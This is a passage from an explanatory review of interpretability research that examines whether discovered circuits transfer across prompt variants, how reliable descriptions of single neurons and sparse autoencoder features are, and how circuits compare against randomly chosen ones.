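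According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit studies test whole components, roughly as source-level testing does. This inflates the accuracy of the edges common to all five sets. In the largest model, their accuracy rises 85 points, from about 12% at edge level to about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, it rises 22 points. A researcher who tested only at source level would conclude that the common edges are enough, although most of their apparent success comes from connections outside the set.

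The 85 points come from a deliberately incomplete circuit in one model, so they are not a typical correction for published scores. A finer test also doesn't always give a lower score. The IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect a difference when there is one. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of it and give an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, ablating attention heads disrupted copying but not recall, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse, so the models clearly used different components for the two rules.

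The same procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were right on 58% of the other rule's prompts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between the two rules' answers. The procedure can therefore detect a stark difference in a model built to have one, but it might miss a subtler one in an ordinary language model.

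The copying experiment could also miss small advantages for circuits tested on their own set. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points. It found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The researchers suspect that resampling ablation produced this advantage, because it was not statistically significant with zero or mean ablation. But zero ablation left circuits in the three largest models almost unable to do the task. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, although not statistically significant. Circuits could therefore still be somewhat specialised to their own set, but this would make little difference to predictions of average accuracy.

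In one experiment that didn't depend on circuits, the researchers took the activations at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted them into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. However, these figures are for the layer where the insertion worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. The result mainly shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, not that they find it in the same way.

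Each edge in these circuits is either kept at every position in the prompt or ablated at every position, so the transfer test would not detect a difference if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions.

### Repeating the other name

The IOI circuit, by contrast, specifies positions, which has a surprising effect when the prompt changes. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on two new kinds of prompt in which the right answer is still Mary. DoubleIO prompts include an extra short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives away the drink, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts also include "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice.

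They calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit:

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small's odds in favour of Mary fall as her name is repeated, from about 33 to 1 on the original prompts to 8 to 1 on DoubleIO and 3 to 1 on TripleIO. The circuit's odds hardly change and are still about 24 to 1 on TripleIO.

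Nainani and colleagues traced this to an effect they call S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, John. In the full model, a DoubleIO prompt has these effects:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that John occurs twice, and also that Mary does.
2. S-inhibition heads receive both signals, and some of them divide their attention between the second John and the second Mary.
3. The name mover heads get a weaker push away from John, so the model prefers Mary by less.

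The original circuit includes paths into the duplicate token heads only from the second John, because no other name occurred twice in the prompts used to find it. The new prompts are difficult because Mary's name is repeated too, but mean-ablating every other path deletes that signal. The S-inhibition heads then mainly suppress John, and the name mover heads copy Mary's name.

The heads' attention fits this explanation. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second John and the second Mary, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John. Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to John in both the full model and the circuit, which may help explain how the full model usually gets the right answer. The original prompts contain no second Mary, so ablating the path from that position doesn't hurt performance on them.

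### New circuits for the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues restored the paths from Mary's repeated mentions by adding 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. This brought the circuits' logit differences much closer to the model's. They fell to 1.62 and 0.97, which are 77% and 79% of the model's values.

Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit. Those edges make up 92% of the edges in one new circuit and 85% in the other. This overlap is partly due to the search method, because the researchers started from the original circuit and added to it. But they also ran the model on the new prompts and measured the effect of every head. They found no new name mover heads, and the original S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects on the name movers.

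The DoubleIO circuit also reproduces an effect of name order that the three-step recipe leaves out. The model's logit difference was about 2.8 when the prompt named Mary first and 1.2 when it named John first, while the circuit's values were 2.5 and 0.9. One previous token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the researchers think it helps determine which repeated name to suppress.

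Whether the circuit transfers to the changed prompt therefore depends on how researchers check. If they compared lists of important heads, they would conclude that transfer was complete. If they ran the original circuit, they would find that it chooses the model's usual answer with far too much confidence. If they relied on the recipe, they would wrongly predict failure, because it discards both names. A recipe that discarded only the most repeated name would still fail on TripleIO, where it would keep John.

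### Changing the wording, length or layout

Rai and colleagues tested a much wider range of changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The variants differed in sentence structure, the number of people or objects, or the labels used for them.

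For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then compared pairs of variants that differed in only one respect. If a circuit from variant A scores 0.60 on variant B's prompts, and B's own circuit scores 0.90 there, the shortfall is 0.30. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise margin, which they estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts for each variant. The median margin was 0.056.

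These are the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct combined:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The pairs also overlap, because each circuit appears in several of them.

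Some of the failures are large. One set of entity-binding prompts lists eight objects and asks about the object at a fixed place in the list. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) Circuits for the other six places scored between 0.29 and 0.82 on questions about the eighth object. The eighth object's circuit had no shortfall on questions about the first, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

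In all three models, circuits for IOI prompts with names failed on prompts that used labels such as "Person X" instead, and vice versa. In Llama, circuits for IOI with three people and IOI with a distracting extra sentence also failed on each other's prompts. The other three pairs that failed in both directions all involved questions about the eighth object in a list.

### What counts as a failure

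Other failures are less serious than the totals suggest. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way transfers, but no addition circuit fell short by more than about 3 points. The noise margins for addition were so narrow that a trivial difference could exceed them.

A circuit can also count as failing on a new form of input even when its score doesn't drop. In Llama, the circuit found on IOI prompts that name the receiver first scored 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts that name the giver first. It counts as failing on the giver-first prompts because the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.99. The giver-first circuit also scored higher on the receiver-first prompts, at 1.01, so the failure reflects a weaker receiver-first circuit rather than a change in the model's mechanism.

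The rule also treats higher scores as better even when they exceed 1. On questions about the third object, Qwen's circuit for that object scored 1.08 and its circuit for the eighth object scored 0.96. The second score is closer to the full model, but the rule counts it as a failure, which helps put the pair among the seven that failed both ways. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, so it preferred the right answer far more strongly than the model did, but the rule counts this as a success. The original IOI circuit, which scored 2.586 on TripleIO, would also pass.

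The noise margin covers variation among the test prompts but not among the prompts used to find the circuits. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants whose circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. So some one-way failures might also occur between two circuits for the same variant, but Rai and colleagues don't report that comparison.

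### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two different tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but below zero on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found using the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

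The mixed circuit appears to be a combination of the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. An edge that matters greatly for half the prompts can score high enough on average to be selected, even if it does little for the other half.

Mixing doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers used plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Seven of the nine task pairs they tested with EAP showed the same pattern as with EAP-IG.

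A high score on a varied dataset is therefore weak evidence that one mechanism handles all of it. This is a bigger problem for researchers who want to describe the mechanism than for those who only want the circuit to reproduce the model's outputs. Using several kinds of prompt to select the circuit may help the second group.

### Sorting prompts before selecting edges

Because averaging attribution scores can hide such differences between prompts, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before selecting any edges. Their version has four steps:

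1. Compute attribution scores for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets of marked edges.
4. Run the usual selection method on each group to get one circuit per group.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from each group worked on prompts from that group's task but scored near zero on most prompts from the other task. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

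Within a single task, clustering gave mixed results. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups made up mostly of one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants for only four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random splits also produced such a pattern for two of the seven. For the remaining 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

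In the within-task tests, the researchers also made grouping easier by setting the number of groups to the known number of variants. When they used the method to determine the number, it divided the prompts into too many groups. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a researcher would need to do before using the matching circuit to predict the model's answer.

### Do the studies conflict?

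*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, while Rai and colleagues conclude that a single task can involve several mechanisms. These claims are compatible, and the results agree where the tasks are most alike. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study counts as a difference. The token-frequency study asks whether circuits do better on their own set than on the others, averaged over all the sets. This average largely cancels out the effects of one circuit being stronger overall or one set of prompts being easier. Applying the same kind of average to pairs from Rai and colleagues gives a fairer comparison. The first row below shows accuracy and the others show faithfulness:

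| What changes | Model | Average on own prompts | Average on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Which person an IOI prompt names first | Llama | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Names or letter labels in IOI | Llama | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Names or letter labels in IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| First or eighth object in a list | Llama | 0.94 | 0.66 |

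On this measure, changing the order of the names makes no more difference than changing the frequency of the words, even though the pair of name orders counts as a failure in one direction. Switching to letter labels or asking about a different object still causes much larger losses than any in the token-frequency study.

Accuracy is also less sensitive than faithfulness, because it depends only on which word the circuit ranks first, while faithfulness falls whenever the logit difference shrinks. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.27 may still rank the right answer first, so the token-frequency study could have missed changes that Rai and colleagues would have detected.

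The selection method seems less likely to explain the disagreement. The token-frequency researchers found their main circuits with ACDC, while Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG. When the token-frequency researchers tried EAP-IG, circuits the same size as ACDC's scored 15% or less in the four larger models. But even with EAP-IG circuits large enough to recover half the model's accuracy, a circuit's advantage on its own set was still under 5 points.

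How much the prompts change also matters. In Qwen, the entity-binding circuits for neighbouring places in the list had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth places, and transfer weakened with distance. Testing the first object's circuit on the second object would therefore be weak evidence of how it does on the eighth.

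## Do descriptions of single neurons hold on other data?

The three-step recipe for indirect object identification covers 26 attention heads working together. Most human-readable accounts cover much less. They consist of a short phrase, such as "song titles", for whatever makes one neuron active. If the phrase is right, a person can read a new sentence and predict whether the neuron will be active on it. This is a prediction about the inside of the network rather than its output, so success here is only a first step towards predicting behaviour. (Researchers can also use neurons' activations to predict a model's mistakes, which requires no description at all.)

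### How a neuron gets its description

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activations.
2. Show the passages with the highest activations to a person or a language model, who writes a phrase for what they have in common.
3. Use the phrase to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and score it by how well the predictions match.

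In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, then estimate the neuron's activations from the description alone. They based each description's score on the correlation between the estimated and real activations. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warns that even a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. A description of when a neuron is active also doesn't explain what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting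 sentences.

Many later studies use a test that needs less compute, in which a language model reads the description and sorts passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to describe 100 randomly chosen neurons from the passages that activated them most, and then to sort 20 new passages for each neuron, half of which activated it. Guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions of neurons in ordinary models scored between 0.57 and 0.67, and descriptions of neurons in a model that allows only a few to be active at once scored 0.87.

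### One neuron, three meanings

The classic warning about describing neurons from their top-activating examples is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that encodes text instead of generating it. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each collection alone suggested a clear but different description of the neuron.

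To find out how common this was, the researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, the novels and a random sample of Wikipedia. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and they used its final encoding of that marker, a list of 768 numbers, to represent the sentence. They treated each position in the list as a neuron.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained a neuron's top ten sentences from one collection. Others contained the top ten for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with random weights. The rest contained sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set:

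| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons showed clear patterns, but the patterns changed with the data, with each neuron averaging 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. The samples are small, but a pattern in a neuron's top sentences appears to be poor evidence that the neuron has a special meaning, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons would probably show one too.

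### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify which collection most sentences came from using BERT's encodings, so the collections occupy different regions of the encoding space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each collection.

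Another cause is that BERT gives similar encodings to similar sentences. The sentences furthest in a given direction are often close neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction itself has no meaning. In support of this, the researchers found that top sentences tended to be nearer neighbours of one another in the sets where annotators saw a pattern than in the sets where they didn't.

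The last cause is human error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. A few unusual sentences do not seem to be responsible for the illusion. It persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences, which made up 48% of all top activations, and even when they removed the most isolated 10%.

BERT's neurons may still encode something. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. Moving along a global concept direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, whatever the starting point. Moving along a dataset-level direction does this only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of sentences about mathematics, with no direction along which they become more common.

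To measure this, they sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. If the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next, they counted that as a trend. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% had a trend in the same direction in all four collections.

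That is still far more than coincidence would produce. If trends in the four collections were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would agree in all four, based on the single-collection rates. The count also misses some real trends, because a word that appears 100 times has only about 20 occurrences per group, and a little noise can break a steady rise. BERT therefore does have global directions, but a trend in one collection is usually not evidence of one.

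### Right about the top, wrong about the rest

Top-activating examples can mislead even within a single collection. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of 100,000 sentences, and 19 of the 20 sentences that activate it most are questions about songs. The collection contains 200 such questions, and the neuron is active on 180 of them, so the other 820 sentences that activate it are not questions about songs.

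The description's precision, the share of matching sentences on which the neuron is active, is 90% (180 of 200). Its recall, the share of sentences activating the neuron that match the description, is 18% (180 of 1,000). The description fits 95% of the examples the researcher read, but it misses 820 of the 1,000 sentences on which the neuron is active.

A vaguer description has the opposite problem. "Questions" might match all of the top 20 and 900 of the 1,000 active sentences, for a recall of 90%. But if the collection contains 20,000 questions, its precision is only 4.5%. Checking a description against the top examples measures recall on the strongest activations alone, so "questions" would score higher than "questions about songs".

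Missing a neuron's weaker activations may matter less for predicting the model's output, because the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the neuron represents. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons were active on all the inputs that matched GPT-4's descriptions of them, and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the described concept to the output.

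### Which scores notice a bad description?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for scoring descriptions. They used neurons that had a good description and labels showing which inputs matched it. In the Missing Labels test, they removed half of the labels at random, which made the description too narrow. In the Extra Labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which made it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and in simulations where neurons matched their concepts perfectly.

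These are some of the results for real networks, as the share of neurons whose score fell:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |

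AUC is the probability that an active input fits the description better than an inactive one. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that are both active and matching, divided by the number that are active, matching or both. F1 and intersection over union passed, as did correlation over all inputs, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference in average activation between matching and other inputs failed the Missing Labels test.

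Most failures occur because neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on 5 of 10,000 inputs, adding five false positives to a perfect description makes half of its positive predictions wrong but lowers its accuracy only from 100% to 99.95%.

A good metric can also mislead when it is computed on unrepresentative inputs. Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, and Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 of each. If a description mislabels 0.2% of all inputs, 25 random inputs will include one of these errors only about 5% of the time, so the errors rarely affect the score. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this explains why descriptions with very high scores in the earlier work had fairly low F1 scores.

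Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages have a similar weakness. A description that fits 90% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones scores 0.9. But if the neuron is active on 1% of ordinary passages, only about 8% of the ordinary passages that fit the description will activate it.

A second experiment used neurons whose correct description was known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, each of which stands for one class. Correlation over all inputs was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66. Even if a metric does well in these checks, its score can still be misleading about other data, because it only measures how well a description fits the inputs used to compute it.

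### Scoring again on new text

A description can also fit by luck the text that produced it, especially if a researcher generates many candidates and keeps the best. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured this for descriptions of single weights. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for about 100 short rules that might pick out those places.

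They then tested whether a rule accounted for the weight's effect. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.10. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 0.075 of that increase, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 0.025. A rule that applies to more than half of the text is too broad to count.

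The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose best rule passed. The sparse models are small transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Stricter test on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
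| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In Pythia-70m, the pass rate fell by more than half on one new sample. It fell further in the last column partly because the test requires both a high average score and statistical confidence that the score isn't noise. The new samples all came from the same source as the original text, so they show how well descriptions hold on unseen text of the same kind. The BERT results suggest that descriptions would do worse on inputs from a different distribution.

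### A set of candidate concepts

A researcher can report every concept that seems plausible for a neuron instead of choosing a single description. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image models with bootstrap resampling, which Méloux and colleagues applied to circuits. Yan and colleagues run a description method on 100 resampled sets of images and record the concept it assigns to the neuron each time. They then add concepts to a set, starting with the most common, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

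Two existing methods for describing neurons were each run repeatedly on different samples of data. Network Dissection compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to judge which concept fits the neuron. For the image classifier ResNet-50, it took an average of 2.1 concepts per neuron to cover 90% of runs with Network Dissection and 3.1 with CLIP-Dissect. For ConvNeXt, a newer classifier, it took 7.0 and 5.6. Network Dissection's most common concept for a ConvNeXt neuron came up in only 28% of runs on average, so running it on another sample would often have given a different concept.

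The method guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. If the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs and leaves out the right concept, then at least 95 runs must have picked a wrong one, which is very unlikely if each run is usually right. The guarantee requires the right concept to be a candidate and to fit the neuron better than all the others by some margin. It also depends on the size of that margin, which a researcher normally doesn't know.

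The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. If a wrong concept happens to fit those images best, most of the runs can make the same mistake. Resampling the Quora questions 100 times would probably have produced "songs" for neuron 221 nearly every time, without revealing the dates or the pockets.

Yan and colleagues also calculate how much data a reliable score needs. Rare concepts need a lot, because only images that contain a concept can be used to measure how often the neuron is active when the concept is present. If one image in 1,000 contains it, a dataset of 10,000 has about ten such images, and their formula gives a margin of error of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 0.04 takes a dataset of about a million images.

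### Good descriptions of a network that has learned nothing

Even a description that predicts activations well on new text may reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. They are trained to reconstruct the original activations from this list. In the main experiments, the list was 64 times as long as the original, with only 32 features active at a time. Researchers describe and score features in the same way as neurons.

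Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had their weights from before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in some of these they kept the trained token encodings. They then had a language model describe 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and judge which tokens would activate them.

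Among the smallest models, features from those with random weights scored somewhat lower than features from trained ones, but the difference narrowed as the models got larger, and in the 6.9-billion-weight model the scores overlapped. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random encoding for each token, even when the same word repeated, and scores fell almost to chance.

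That control suggests that random weights do so well because a random network receives the same encoding every time the word "papers" occurs, and its layers keep that encoding distinct enough from those of other words for an autoencoder to detect it. One feature from an untrained model was active on "papers", and another on "trainers". Such features are easy to describe, and the descriptions correctly predict their activations on new text. But the regularity comes from the text, and the untrained network's outputs are meaningless even when the descriptions of its features are accurate.

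Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different tokens yet still matched their descriptions. In random models, features mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

### What critics reply

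In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters accept the result but blame the scoring method rather than the autoencoders. They argue that single-token features are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score and hide the lack of more complex features. One commenter would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse. Another quotes a 2023 test in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. The autoencoder also found many single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

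Heap and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that high average scores don't show that autoencoders have found learned features in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find them.

Other tests support the critics, but not consistently. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, reports only slightly higher description scores for a trained model than for a random one. The trained model did much better when a probe had to predict a label from a few features, but the random model did better on a test of whether ablating a few features disrupts the probe for one label without affecting the others. These results are hard to interpret because the benchmark was designed to compare autoencoders trained on the same model.

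*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how features affect one another instead of when they are active. In trained networks, each feature entering an MLP layer strongly affected relatively few of the features leaving it, whereas the effects were always spread much more widely in networks with random weights. A measure of computation may therefore detect learning that description scores miss.

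### Random weights are not random components

A random-weights control applies the same procedure for finding and describing features to a network that has learned nothing. If the resulting descriptions score as well as those for the trained network, a high score is not evidence of learning. Another control uses the trained network but chooses components at random. If these do as well as the selected components, the selection method has added nothing, although the network may have learned a great deal.

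The random directions in BERT are an example of the second kind of control, because BERT kept its trained weights. A test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is another, because it kept the trained model and made only parts of the autoencoder random. Descriptions scored 0.87 for how well they fitted the features of these partly random autoencoders, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In the same paper, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in artificial data, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

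A selection method can pass one control and fail the other. If a trained network spread the same information evenly over all its neurons, the hundred that the method ranked highest would be far more useful than a hundred from a network with random weights, but no more useful than any other hundred from the trained network.

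## Do randomly chosen circuits reproduce the model's behaviour?

Random directions in BERT seemed as meaningful as single neurons, so circuits should also be compared with random ones. A faithfulness of 0.8 is only impressive if most other sets of edges of the same size score lower under the same ablation. Small random circuits almost always fail in language models, but in a small physics model some random subsets do as well as the chosen one. The outcome depends on how many parts the task needs and how easily other parts can replace them.

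### A test against random circuits

Shi and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in 2024:

1. Measure how far the circuit's score on the task is from the full model's.
2. Draw 100 random circuits and measure each of them in the same way.
3. Count how many of them the proposed circuit beats.
4. Use a binomial test to decide whether the count is high enough to conclude that the circuit would beat at least 90% of all such random circuits.

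Winning 90 of the 100 comparisons is not enough, because a circuit that really beats slightly under 90% of random circuits could easily do that by luck. If the true rate is exactly 90%, the probability of at least 96 wins is

$$\sum_{k=96}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{100-k} \approx 0.024$$

The circuit needs 96 wins to pass, because the probability of at least 95 is 0.058, just above the usual 5% level. This is strict enough that a circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits would pass only 44% of the time. One that beats 98% would pass about 95% of the time.

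Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by taking random walks through the network from input to output, adding each path to the circuit until it had the number of edges they wanted. They could therefore also compare a small proposed circuit with much larger random ones.

### Results for published circuits

The tests covered the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings, and an induction circuit from a two-layer model. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

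All four circuits were more faithful than random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

However, none of these circuits was equivalent to the full model. If a circuit and the model were equally good at a task, each should outscore the other on about half the inputs, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%. The test ignores how large the gap in scores is, so a circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail badly.

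The researchers also removed each circuit and left the rest of the model running. This did significantly more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size for IOI, Greater-Than and induction, but not for docstrings. When the random edges came only from outside the circuit, removing the circuit did more harm in all four cases.

With resampling ablation, removing the whole model hurt performance on IOI and Greater-Than less than removing the circuit alone. This could happen if the remaining components push towards the wrong answer, as they can when a circuit's faithfulness falls below 0. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality.

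A related test checks whether the parts of the model outside the circuit still contain information about the task. If they contain none, their score on each input should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Shi and colleagues found a dependence for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings, but not for induction. This supports the induction circuit, although they did not measure how often the test would miss a real dependence.

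### Unnecessary edges

A circuit can outperform random circuits and still contain many edges it doesn't need. To find these edges, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each circuit. Assuming the added paths are irrelevant, these changes show how much removing an irrelevant edge affects the score. An edge in the original circuit may be unnecessary if removing it affects the score no more than that.

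About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without reducing the circuit's faithfulness. The test found no unnecessary edges in the induction circuit. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. According to the main text, it has no unnecessary edges, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges mattered more than the random ones.

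### Why small random circuits usually fail

Suppose a task needs $m$ particular edges, and a random circuit keeps each edge of the model with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it keeps all $m$ is

$$p^m$$

With $m = 20$, a random circuit that keeps 90% of the model's edges contains all 20 needed edges about 12% of the time, and one that keeps half the edges does so about once in a million tries. Nainani and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 110 edges. If the task needed them all, a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges would contain them about once in 100,000 tries.

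The IOI circuit outperforms random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring circuit outperforms random circuits with 30%. The larger figure may reflect how many edges the task needs rather than how well the researchers chose them. A random circuit is unlikely to include every edge in a large necessary set, so it can keep most of the model and still fail.

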